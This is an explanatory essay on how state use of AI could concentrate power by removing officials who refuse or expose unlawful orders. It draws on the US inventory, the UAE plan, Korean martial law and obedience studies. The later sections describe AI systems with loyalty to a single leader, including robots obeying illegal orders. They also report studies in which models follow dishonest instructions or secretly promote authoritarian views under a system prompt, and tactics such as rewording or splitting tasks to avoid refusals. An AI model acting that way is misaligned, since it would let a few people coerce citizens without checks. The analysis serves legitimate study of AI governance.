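# Government automation with AI and the concentration of power: how state use differs from corporate use

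## What is being automated and what concentration of power means

Government automation with artificial intelligence (AI) means giving AI systems work that public officials used to do, such as processing applications, analysing data, drafting decisions and advising leaders. Governments have used computers to calculate taxes and print notices for decades. Newer systems can also read a case file, weigh the evidence in it and act on the result. Ministers who adopt them expect faster and cheaper services. Some scholars warn that when a government needs fewer people to carry out its decisions, fewer people could stop a bad one. They add that this matters more in a state than in a company because a state can use force and compel obedience.

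The sociologist Max Weber described the modern state as a machine-like apparatus of impersonal rules, which brings equal treatment and efficiency but leaves less room for individual autonomy. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, treat public-sector AI as a continuation of this rationalization. They distinguish the harm an AI system does when it fails to work as advertised from the harm it does when it works "too well", for example by centralising decisions as its operators wished. Better testing can catch the first problem but does little about the second, and the argument about concentrated power is mostly about the second.

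### Procedure and judgement

Governments can automate two kinds of official work. *Administrative automation* is the use of software to carry out steps of official procedure, such as checking eligibility, issuing notices and granting permits. It often needs only fixed rules, not AI. *AI analysis* is the use of AI for the thinking part of the work, such as sorting information, assessing cases, forecasting, drafting and advising. For example, the US tax agency is using AI analysis when a model ranks which returns its staff should audit, and administrative automation when software sends the audit notice.

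Mökander and Schroeder make a related distinction between automating routine tasks and optimising policy. Software that calculates a tax return automates a task, while software that searches for the tax schedule most likely to reduce inequality helps to make policy. AI analysis includes both assessing a single return and searching for a schedule, so it can displace the judgement of a clerk or a senior adviser. Lawyers and political scientists call the clerk's judgement *discretion*, the room an official has to judge how, or whether, a rule applies to a case.

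### One benefit claim at three degrees of automation

Suppose a former soldier claims disability compensation for a damaged knee and hearing loss. Someone has to collect her service and medical records, check that she qualifies, judge how far her service caused her injuries, set the payment and write to her.

**AI advises and an official decides.** Software gathers the records, summarises them and suggests a rating. A caseworker reads the file, agrees or disagrees, and signs. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has a system whose name, Automated Decision Support, suggests this arrangement. According to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026), it helped cut the average processing time for claims from 141 days to 81. The department reported 94% accuracy for individual issues but 83% for whole claims. If a typical claim held three issues and errors were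 independent, we would expect a gap of that size, since 0.94³ is about 0.83. The figures do not separate the software's errors from the staff's.

**AI decides and an official reviews.** Now the software sets the rating and drafts the letter, and a caseworker examines the decision before or after it takes effect. This is *human review*. Little has changed on paper, but where the review comes afterwards, a caseworker who does nothing lets the decision stand, whereas doing nothing with the software's advice held the claim up. To stop the decision, she has to notice a problem, object and probably explain herself. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can leave the software in effect making the decisions without any change in the office's rules, if caseworkers come to sign whatever it suggests.

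**An AI agent handles the whole case.** An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task on its own. The agent requests the records, assesses them, decides the case, arranges the payment and answers the claimant's questions. Officials see the exceptions and appeals, but in other cases they may never open the file.

Such agents already handle some simpler matters. In July 2026 the government of Ajman, one of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), announced that an agent had renewed a trade licence. According to WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), the system warns the business before its licence expires, an assistant arranges the renewal of the tenancy contract with the municipality if one is due, and then it renews the licence. A renewal requires little judgement, so automating one should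 not count as the same achievement as automating a contested disability claim, which requires a great deal.

In practice it is hard to tell whether AI is advising on a decision or making it. US federal rules put extra safeguards on "high-impact" AI, defined as AI whose output serves as a principal basis for an agency's decision or action. The Biden administration's test was whether a system would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called the current definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told the same outlet that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process at all. Wirtschafter's Brookings analysis, *Assessing the state of AI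 adoption across the federal government* (2026), identifies 32 uses that agencies moved out of the riskier category between 2024 and 2025, nine of them law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI did not form the principal basis of a decision.

### Whose cooperation a decision needs

*Concentration of power* is a fall in the number of people whose consent or cooperation is needed to make and carry out decisions that bind others. Consent is mostly needed to make a decision, as when a legislature must vote or a judge must sign a warrant, while cooperation is mostly needed to carry it out.

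Power is more concentrated when a leader needs fewer people to cooperate, and that number may be far lower than the number on the payroll. For example, a benefits office with 200 caseworkers might be able to keep up with its work as long as 150 of them follow orders. A minister who wants the office to refuse every claim from a disfavoured group then needs at least 150 people to go along. If software takes over all but 20 of the jobs, the minister needs only those 20 and the technicians who control the software, even though neither the benefits law nor the minister's formal authority has changed.

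*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers the far end of this scale, where a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. It starts from the same premise, that leaders of a large project have to persuade many workers that the work is good, or at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 people at its peak. An AI workforce would remove the need for this persuasion. A reader can accept that argument for a benefits office or a tax agency without accepting the profile's forecast for the whole world.

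People often run concentration together with three other things.

People most often confuse concentration of power with a more capable state. The US agency that runs the public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid receives 4 to 5 million claims a day and has roughly 500 fraud investigators. According to FedTech, it now runs about 250 AI models daily to flag suspicious bills. The agency reported savings of nearly $2 billion in the first year of its fraud "war room", where lawyers, investigators and the inspector general's office spend hours on the riskiest cases. It catches more fraud, but it still needs those people to agree before it acts on the hardest cases.

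Concentration of power is also separate from the size of the state. The growth of modern taxation created large bureaucracies, but Mökander and Schroeder note that people who pay taxes are more likely to demand representation, and that governments that need the revenue have reason to make concessions to them. The state grew while rulers came to depend on the consent of more people. Conversely, a government that dismissed half its staff and ran the remaining work from one office would be smaller, but its power would be more concentrated.

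Automation can also lead a state to make more mistakes. In the Netherlands, a fraud-detection system wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of childcare-benefit fraud, and the scandal brought down the government. The families suffered badly, but the country's leaders still needed other people's consent, since a scandal could remove them from office.

Concentration of power is not bad by definition, either. Mökander and Schroeder report an argument by Sparks and Jayaram that automating the work of front-line officials makes citizens freer, because they no longer depend on the arbitrary will of individual officials. Such a reform may well concentrate power as defined here and still be worth having.

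### The US inventory

The fullest official record of government AI is the inventory that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) compiles each year from US agencies' own reports. OMB published the 2025 edition on 14 April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses, of which 1,818 were deployed or in pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

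Press reports put the growth over the previous year at either 105% or about 70%, depending on which 2024 count they use. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) starts from 1,757 uses, which gives the higher figure. FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* records that the 2024 inventory ultimately reached 2,133, and from that base the rise is 69%. Even the lower figure overstates the change in what agencies do. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman attributed the jump to fuller reporting of research uses.

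AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party reconstruction from OMB's data file, counts 1,479 uses in pre-deployment, 440 in pilot, 1,040 deployed and 314 retired. Another 338 entries have none of these labels. The widely quoted figure of 1,818 is exactly the sum of the pilots, the deployed systems and these 338 entries, so it seems to include everything that agencies did not mark as planned or retired. The firmer number for working systems is 1,040, or 29% of the list. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, find in the list "many disturbing-seeming plans" to hand sensitive functions to AI, and a good part of the list is still only planned.

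Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact. As of 13 April, 215 of these were at Veterans Affairs, 114 at the Justice Department and 55 at Homeland Security, according to *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that only 90 of the VA's were deployed that month, and they include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations. Such a medical aid can do great harm if it errs, but it has little to do with who controls the state. Across the whole inventory, AI Analytics counts 285 uses under law enforcement and 56 under benefits processing, compared with 758 under science, though agencies left the category blank for many entries.

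The inventory also leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in force and surveillance. According to Brookings, it does not cover AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency either, which the Trump administration launched in 2025 to tackle waste and fraud. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report ordinary commercial products as a group, including chatbots, which are probably the AI that most officials use. An OMB official told FedScoop that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. The inventory therefore shows that AI has spread widely through the civilian government, but not how many decisions now depend on it.

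### The UAE plan

The UAE has a far more ambitious plan, announced by its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, on 23 April 2026, to move half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to "agentic" AI within two years. Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "analyses, decides, executes". According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the aim is "autonomous execution and decision-making", and the government will assess ministers and directors general on how quickly they adopt agentic AI.

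That wording describes an agent that handles the whole case, but the steps taken so far are more mixed. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* reports that the Cabinet approved a list of services for the first phase and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees. It also told each ministry to form a team that would set its own targets and indicators. On 20 May the government launched its first four agents, for procurement, tax audit, customer service and technical support. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat* (2026) mostly describes them as assistants to staff. The procurement agent "supports procurement teams", and the customer-service agent gives employees faster access to information.

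Individual emirates run most of the services that already complete transactions automatically, while the 50% target is federal. Besides Ajman's trade licence, WAM, the state news agency, cites an Abu Dhabi platform that automatically renews certain licences and medical appointments. Dubai's electricity and water authority announced that it had made 16 of its 21 services autonomous in under 90 days, but 13 of those 16 rely on a single framework for reconciling payments.

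By late November the official wording had softened. WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026) gives the target as moving half of operations, procedures and services to models "supported by Agentic AI", a phrase that could cover software that only advises. The change may be loose drafting or a quiet retreat. All of these accounts come from the government or media reporting its announcements, and none includes an independent check of how many cases an agent has decided without an official. Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, called the plan "reckless" in a commentary soon after it was announced in April. They were judging what the government had promised, and the four agents launched in May fall well short of that.

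### The argument in five premises

The case that government automation concentrates power, and that it matters more than the same automation in a company, needs five claims.

1. **State power needs many people.** Leaders depend on officials, police officers and soldiers to carry out decisions, and these people can refuse, disclose, delay or use their own judgement. A restraint that comes from people inside the institution is an *internal check*. South Korea's brief martial law in December 2024 is a recent test of this premise.

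2. **AI can do much of their work under central direction.** Whoever controls the systems can then direct work that once took many willing people. The strongest version adds *singular loyalty*, the property of an AI workforce that obeys one leader or small group ahead of the law or the institution. 80,000 Hours gives the example of military AI that its makers train to be loyal to a head of state.

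3. **AI makes watching people and enforcing the law cheaper.** A state that could once afford to follow a few suspects, or to penalise a fraction of minor offences, could do both on a much larger scale.

4. **A government holds powers that companies lack, so the same gain in control matters more.** It can tax, imprison and use force. It also limits *exit*, a person's ability to leave an institution or stop dealing with it: an unhappy customer can often change supplier, while an unhappy taxpayer has to emigrate.

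5. **Existing oversight will not make up the difference.** Courts, legislatures, auditors and the press would have to grow stronger as the internal checks weaken, and the argument holds that they will not. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh expect accountability to erode "through a series of procurement decisions that quietly displace human oversight".

The first two premises together yield concentration as defined above, because if many people could block a decision and software can replace them, fewer people can block it. How much this matters depends on whom the software replaces. Replacing clerks but not police officers or soldiers would reduce the number of people who can block a decision, but leave in place those whose refusal can stop a leader from using force. Under premise 3, the remaining few can also do more. This premise does not depend on the first two, since a state with a full human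 workforce could still buy cheap surveillance. Premise 4 distinguishes states from companies. Without it, the argument would apply equally to any large employer that replaced its staff with software. Premise 5 is about the net effect, so someone who thinks that courts and legislatures will adapt can accept the first four premises and still reject the conclusion.

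## Officials who can refuse or expose an order

A leader who wants something unlawful done normally has to ask other people, who may refuse, work slowly or tell a journalist. The argument's premises are that this limits what leaders can do and that AI could remove the limit.

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, published by Lawfare in May 2026, the legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter describe how subordinates can limit a US president because their incentives differ from his. The law protects them at work if they refuse to break it, and a later administration may prosecute them if they do break it. They also bring moral and political commitments to the job. An AI system has none of these reasons to resist unless someone builds them in. The scholars expect that, unless the law requires otherwise, developers will optimise AI systems to obey the officials they work for and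 ultimately the president.

They treat the loss of people who could expose an order as a separate problem. Americans learned from insiders about the My Lai massacre of Vietnamese villagers, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq and the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. A government will want its AI systems to keep secrets, so by default they will not leak. Officials who understand this may give AI their most controversial work.

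Officials who refuse an order can usually block it only if there are many of them or they hold a post that the order must pass through. One person with a document may be enough to expose it.

### Loyalty to one person

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, takes the argument furthest, examining how a small group could use AI to seize a state. It starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, whose allegiance they have to earn and keep. Leaders would not have to do this with an AI workforce that was loyal only to them. The report concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as military planning and hacking, including robots that can replace soldiers. It acknowledges that this is far beyond the systems of 2025.

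They do not expect singular loyalty by default, because governments and armies would face close scrutiny and many people would press them to make their AI follow the law, established rules and ethical norms. They still worry about it, partly because leaders have everyday reasons to want loyal systems. A president with no intention of staging a coup may still prefer software that carries out his programme without argument, and he has the formal authority to ask for it. Correct behaviour is also hard to define, since leaders do have legitimate authority, and in a constitutional crisis a court and a president may disagree about what the law requires. A war or other emergency could also lead a government to install such systems in a hurry.

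In one of their scenarios, a popular president announces that AI will work throughout the executive branch. He demands that it put his directives first, with only minimal checks on whether they are legal. The press protests and officials resign, but he still replaces staff with loyal AI systems. The courts, under pressure from him, allow it.

The officials who resign in this scenario are using the internal check in the ordinary way, but it fails because the president can replace them with AI systems, without secrecy or force. He still needs human officials to buy the systems, install them and hand over the work, so staff and courts have the most leverage before the change begins and lose some with each office that switches over.

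The head of state in the report's military scenario also argues that the army's new robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. Their makers train them to follow both him and the law without settling which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. According to Forethought, today's military AI only follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for legality. A robot army that could stop a coup would sometimes have to refuse an officer who insisted that his order was legal, and generals may not want to buy one. Law-following AI is an attempt to solve this problem by designing systems that would refuse unlawful instructions even from their owners.

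There is a respectable case for more obedience, because officials can also stall a lawful policy that voters chose. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter accept that letting a president carry out his agenda more easily would bring real benefits. They add that reasonable people disagree about how far bureaucratic friction is a proper check. The premise requires only that people refuse the worst orders often enough to matter, and there is some historical evidence on that.

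### Martial law in Seoul

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, where his opponents had a majority. The Assembly could lift martial law by a vote, so he had to keep lawmakers out of the chamber. Enough of them got past the blockade to vote it down, and the decree lasted about six hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former South Korean president receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026).

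The lawmakers had time to gather partly because officers had stalled. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) names several of them. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, whose approval the special forces needed to fly helicopters over Seoul, refused three times because nobody would tell him clearly what the flights were for. The helicopters landed at 23:40, about 40 minutes late. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun was ordered to bring lawmakers out of the building but told his troops not to cross the bridge to the island where it stands. When the head of military counterintelligence ordered the seizure of the election commission's servers, all seven lawyers in his legal office objected. The legal director of the Army's 1st Corps advised that its orders were illegal, and the corps sent no troops, although other corps did.

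Many of the soldiers who did go deliberately delayed. A lawmaker quoted in The Korea Times (2024) credited the unit at the election commission with "passive resistance" because its members ate instant noodles at a convenience store instead of taking the servers. Vague orders made this easier, since an unwilling officer can interpret them narrowly. A retired general cited in The Diplomat (2025) said that field commanders received only broad directives.

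The helicopters still landed about 80 minutes before the lawmakers passed their resolution at around 1 a.m., so the vote depended on the troops holding back after they arrived as well as on the delay. Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces commander, said three days later that he had defied an order to drag lawmakers out because the order was clearly illegal, according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). According to a fuller account in The Korea Times (2024), he stopped after his field commanders reported, "We cannot proceed," which would mean that the refusal began with his subordinates.

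In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Kwak to nine years in prison and four other commanders to between 10 and 18 years, The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports. According to a Korean-language account of the ruling, 최 (2026), *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형*, the judges found that Kwak had played the leading part in sending special forces to the Assembly, but reduced his sentence because he had cooperated with investigators from the start. Another of the five, Lee Jin-woo, had told his men to go unarmed. The judges counted this in his favour, but attributed the absence of direct force to passive field commanders and soldiers and to citizens who resisted. The court thus found, after a trial, that reluctant subordinates had limited what their commanders could do.

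Other officers obeyed throughout. The Korea Times' *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role* (2026) reports the conviction of Kim Hyun-tae, who was accused of leading the troops who broke the Assembly's windows and cut its power. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, sent police to the Assembly, and a court gave him 12 years for his part in the blockade, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon's defense minister gets 30 years as others face prison* (2026). Won, however, credits him with ignoring a later order to arrest lawmakers. Cho and Kwak each carried out an early order but not a later, more extreme one. If everyone had acted as they did, the outcome would have depended on lawmakers reaching the chamber, and 190 of them did. They voted unanimously, and the soldiers then withdrew, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

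The soldiers may also have feared prosecution. Semafor's *South Korea's military resisted martial law attempt* (2024) reports a lawmaker's suggestion that they moved slowly because participants in earlier coups had been prosecuted. The recent prison sentences give future officers more reason to hesitate. They cannot deter software, although they might deter the people who configure it.

### Nixon and the tax agency

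In September 1972 John Dean, the White House counsel, gave Johnnie Walters, the commissioner of the US Internal Revenue Service, a list of several hundred supporters of George McGovern, President Richard Nixon's election opponent. The White House wanted the agency to investigate them. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in his safe. In 1973 Dean told a Senate inquiry about the White House's lists of "enemies", and Walters gave his copy to a congressional committee.

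Two officials were enough here because the request had to pass through them. The rest of the agency's 1970s workforce never had to decide whether to comply. If a model had picked the returns to audit and the White House had been able to go directly to the technicians who ran it, Walters's refusal would have mattered much less.

The same agency yielded more readily to political pressure in other cases. From 1969 to 1973 it ran a unit, later called the Special Services Staff, that compiled files on more than 11,000 people and organisations, many of them because of their political activities. A president could also look for a new commissioner if the current one refused a request. Walters's predecessor, Randolph Thrower, lost his job in 1971 after resisting pressure from the White House.

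In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating him. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. Robert Bork, the third in line at the Justice Department, carried out the order. The refusals didn't save Cox's job, but they were public, and within days the House of Representatives was moving towards impeachment.

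### When people go along

Other cases count against the premise. In July 1942 the commander of Germany's Reserve Police Battalion 101 told his men to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów in occupied Poland. He offered to excuse the older men who did not feel up to it. According to the historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), about a dozen of nearly 500 men came forward at once. More dropped out during the day, but the battalion still murdered some 1,500 people. Because the men had little to fear from accepting the offer, this case is stronger evidence against the premise than one in which refusers expected to be shot.

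The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran experiments on obedience at Yale University in the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, and the other person was an actor. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers went to the highest setting, marked 450 volts. Later researchers found that some volunteers doubted the shocks were real, so the figure may overstate how many people would knowingly do serious harm.

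Two variations of Milgram's obedience experiment are more useful here than its best-known result. When two actors posing as volunteers refused to continue, only 4 of 40 real volunteers continued to the end. When someone else gave the shocks and the volunteer only did a supporting task, 37 of 40 did. Staff in a large government office can see colleagues refuse, but most of them do only a small part of a job, and the worst of it happens elsewhere. Automation would probably reduce the influence of colleagues who refuse before it ended this division of labor, since an official who works with software has fewer colleagues to follow.

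### One hundred officials and one model

The more officials an order requires, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse or disclose it. If an order requires 100 officials, and each independently has a 2% chance of refusing or disclosing it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If AI cuts the number required to five, that chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, even though each official is as likely to refuse or disclose the order as before.

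If copies of one model replace all 100 officials, there is one chance of refusal instead of 100 separate ones, because copies that receive the same instruction give nearly identical answers. If the model has a 2% chance of refusing the order, the average number of refusals is still two, but there is a 98% chance that every copy obeys and a 2% chance that every copy refuses.

Which office is safer depends on how many refusals it takes to defeat the order:

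| Refusals needed | 100 independent officials | 100 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% |
| 5 | 5% | 2% |
| 6 | 1.5% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 2% |

If a single disclosure would stop the order, the human office is far safer. If the order fails only when six or more people stop work, the AI office is slightly safer, and its advantage grows as that number rises, because a model's refusal leaves nobody to do the work. Many orders are like this. A benefits office that needs only 150 of its 200 caseworkers can lose 50, and the Józefów battalion carried on after a dozen men, a little over 2%, dropped out at the outset. One refusal also does little if the leader can ask the next person in line, as happened with Cox's dismissal.

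Assuming that officials decide independently overstates the chance that someone in a human office will refuse. Officials hear the same news and fear the same boss, and the leader may have chosen them for their loyalty, so they tend to make the same decision. Suppose that half the time the staff are so frightened or carefully picked that nobody would refuse, and half the time each has a 4% chance of refusing. Each official's average chance of refusing is still 2%, but the chance of at least one refusal drops from 87% to 49%.

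Officials can also strengthen each other's resolve. If each of the seven Korean military lawyers had decided alone, with a 2% chance of objecting, their unanimous objection would have been practically impossible. But they had the same training, followed the same legal rules and worked in one office. A leader with staff like that faces fewer isolated refusals and more collective ones, which are the kind that can stop work.

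Using 2% for the model overstates the protection the AI office offers in one respect. A minister who tested a secret order on 100 officials would give it away, but he could test it on a model in private and, if the model refused, reword the order or choose a different model. After a few attempts, the chance that his chosen model refuses the real order could be close to zero. He loses this advantage if someone outside his control selects the model and sets its instructions.

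### How AI systems respond to bad instructions

The calculation does not show how often real models refuse. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) compared them with people. The researchers had 390 Americans write instructions telling an agent how to report ten die rolls. The writer earned a cent for each point reported, and so had a reason to ask for lies. The researchers gave the instructions to 975 other people and to GPT-4, a model from the American company OpenAI. The human agents could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted, so honesty could cost them money.

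In a second experiment, people earned money by sorting numbers and owed 35% of it as a tax to the Red Cross. An agent reported the income for them, and declaring none of it counted as full cheating.

Across the two tasks, people followed roughly 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions. AI models followed about 60% of them in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. The gap remained when the researchers gave people the instructions written for machines and vice versa, so it did not arise simply because the writers had been blunter with the machines.

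The researchers then tried to make four models more honest with three messages, ranging from a general reminder about fairness to a flat ban on misreporting. They put each message either in the *system prompt* (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or at the end of the user's prompt. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 became mostly honest under all six combinations. The three newer models still complied with dishonest requests in most cases, except when the flat ban came at the end of the user's prompt. In a ministry, the official giving the order would write that prompt, and an official who wants something dishonest done has no reason to add a line forbidding it.

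Another experiment in the same paper is relevant to the minister who looks for a willing agent. Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent by looking at its past reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and picked fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people.

We should be careful about applying these rates to government. The human agents stood to lose only a few cents, had no boss and would never meet the person instructing them. A civil servant with a mortgage may refuse far less often, which would narrow the gap between people and models. AI companies have also replaced the models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with newer ones. Still, the experiment shows that a person and a model can respond very differently to the same dishonest instructions.

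An operator may not need to find a compliant model if he can make his current one compliant with a paragraph of instructions. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models from the United States, Europe, Russia and China for authoritarian views, such as support for harming people when a proper authority approves it. The tests used questionnaires written for humans, short scenarios and 1,000 realistic writing requests about politics. On the writing requests, the models rarely endorsed such views, at rates between about 1% and 8%. The researchers then added a system prompt telling each model to secretly promote authoritarian views.

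Fifteen of the 17 models shifted. Claude Haiku 4.5, from the American company Anthropic, refused outright, and the Russian YandexGPT 5 Lite barely changed. The test covered only 14 distinct models, because four of the 17 are the same small model at different stages of training. Einwiller and colleagues could not explain the Russian result, and a small model might stay unchanged because it is bad at following unusual instructions, so Claude's refusal is better evidence that a developer can build in resistance.

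This test measured only the opinions a model would express, and whether it will write a pamphlet praising obedience does not show whether it would process an order to cancel pensions. The result matters for singular loyalty mainly because the change took so little work. The researchers wrote one set of instructions without retraining anything, and in a real deployment the same instructions could govern every copy.

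In a third test, *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 American and Chinese models 576 requests for help with gaining power or taking it away. The models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user would gain power and nobody would lose it, 14.5% of those in which someone else would lose power without benefit to the user, and 23.6% of those in which the user would take power from someone else. Refusal rates rose in that order for all 24 models. For requests to take power, the rate rose from 13.8% when the target was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society.

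The average model already distinguishes a power grab from ordinary ambition, and objects more when more people would lose. But it still helped with nearly three in five attempts to take power from a society. Models refused requests set in government more often than average, but they showed a similar tendency with control requests about government that involved no power grab, so they may just be cautious about the subject.

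The differences between models matter more to a government buyer than the averages. Individual models refused between 1% and about 35% of all the power requests. A leader who controls procurement can choose the model that refuses least and have every desk use it. An agency that used several models from different developers would regain some of the variety of a human staff, although a leader could still send questionable requests to the model most likely to comply.

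Martorell and colleagues also rewrote the requests to come from an AI agent, which roughly doubled the odds of refusal for each kind of power request. This could help limit such requests in a ministry where agents pass instructions to one another, but the researchers point out that it gives agents a reason to pose as humans.

The test requests mentioned no illegal or harmful means, so the refusal rates do not measure how a model would respond to a plainly unlawful order. Each model also answered only once, with reasoning switched off, and a preliminary check on eight models found that reasoning lowered refusals on average. A determined official could ask again. He could also divide the job so that one copy of a model compiles a list of names, a second matches addresses and a third drafts the letters. Like the volunteers in Milgram's experiment who only did a supporting task, none of the copies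 would handle the part that looks wrong. Software makes this division easy because the copies do not communicate unless someone connects them.

None of the three tests put a model inside an agency, with real case files, access to official systems and a superior claiming legal authority. A government can also commission a version trained differently from the public one, and tests of public models are weak evidence of how that version would behave. An agency's system might refuse more often than the tested models because the agency added legal checks, or less often because it removed the developer's restrictions.

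The tests also measured only whether a model would do as asked. None let it report the request to an inspector, a court or a legislature, although disclosure is the greatest advantage of a large human staff. Köbis and colleagues mention that giving a task to a machine may leave more evidence than giving it to a person, which is a possible substitute for disclosure by staff. A stored instruction could be used to convict a minister if someone outside the minister's control can read it.

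## Central control over officials' decisions

Officials who resist a policy more often use their discretion than refuse outright. They read a vague rule generously, ask for one more document or treat an applicant as an exception. A leader who wants tighter control can keep the same staff and take away that discretion. Governments started doing this with computers decades ago, usually to handle more cases and to treat people alike.

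### From the counter to the software

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) described three stages in the automation of large Dutch agencies. In a *street-level bureaucracy*, officials deal with the public directly and have a lot of discretion over who gets a benefit or a penalty. In a *screen-level bureaucracy*, they still handle each case, but through a computer whose forms and decision trees settle much of the decision in advance. In a *system-level bureaucracy*, software makes nearly all the decisions, and the key people are the analysts and designers who build it.

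Officials at first used their own judgement to award Dutch student grants. They decided whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough, and they estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They sometimes phoned students to ask how they were doing. They also decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Computers came into use in the mid-1960s, at first only to store records and print decisions. But computers need standard inputs, so the agency had to turn more of its officials' judgements into fixed criteria with each step it automated.

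A hypothetical café owner's permit application illustrates where the discretion goes. She wants to put four tables on the pavement, and the city's rules require her to leave "enough room for pedestrians".

At street level, an officer visits the café and measures 1.4 metres between its tables and a lamp post. He knows the street is quiet, so he approves the permit on condition that the owner takes the tables in on market days. A colleague might have refused it. A mayor who wants fewer pavement cafés has to persuade the officers, who can still approve the ones they think deserve a permit.

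At screen level, the officer types the width into a form. The software requires at least 1.5 metres, so it marks the application for refusal. He can override the software, but he must choose a reason from a list, and his manager can see how often he overrides it. The form has no field for market days, so he can no longer make that compromise.

At system level, the owner applies online. The software takes the width from the city's digital map and sends a refusal within seconds, and no official looks at the street. Somebody still used discretion in deciding that "enough room" means 1.5 metres, that the map is good enough evidence, and what should happen when the map is out of date. They made these decisions once, for every café in the city. If the mayor now wants fewer cafés, he needs one person to change 1.5 metres to 2.

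Bovens and Zouridis thought that computing had almost perfected the implementation of the law, but asked who would control the discretion of the people who design the systems. Zouridis, Van Eck and Bovens (2020) later extended the idea to agencies that use data science to decide where to intervene.

Older software unintentionally left officials some discretion because programmers could not code every rule. They could code a rule measured in metres, but an official had to decide whether a café would be "a nuisance to the neighbours". A language model can apply that phrase to a site plan and a page of complaints, well or badly, and a manager can make the standard stricter by rewriting a sentence. AI can therefore centralise judgements that older software left to officials. The person who rewrites the sentence may be an ally of the mayor, a career official or a contractor, and scholars disagree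 about which of them ends up in charge.

### A model of the president's wishes

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes five ways AI could strengthen the US presidency: lasting emergencies that justify emergency powers, near-total enforcement of the law, government messages that flood public debate, security decisions too fast and secret to oversee, and central control over the executive branch. The first four expand what a president can do, while the fifth affects whether officials do it the way the president wants.

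The title refers to the *unitary executive theory*, which holds that the US constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore control everyone who uses it. Lawyers have argued about the theory mainly in disputes over which officials the president may dismiss. Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, thinks the practical obstacle has always mattered more than the legal one, because even a president who could dismiss anyone could not supervise nearly three million employees. In 1952 President Truman predicted that his successor, General Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen".

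AI could remove this obstacle in four steps. The White House would first need to see what officials are doing. Their email runs on centrally managed systems and US law gives them little privacy at work, so AI could search their messages and memos for signs of delay or dissent. An openly available model would be enough for this task, and its developer could not withdraw it.

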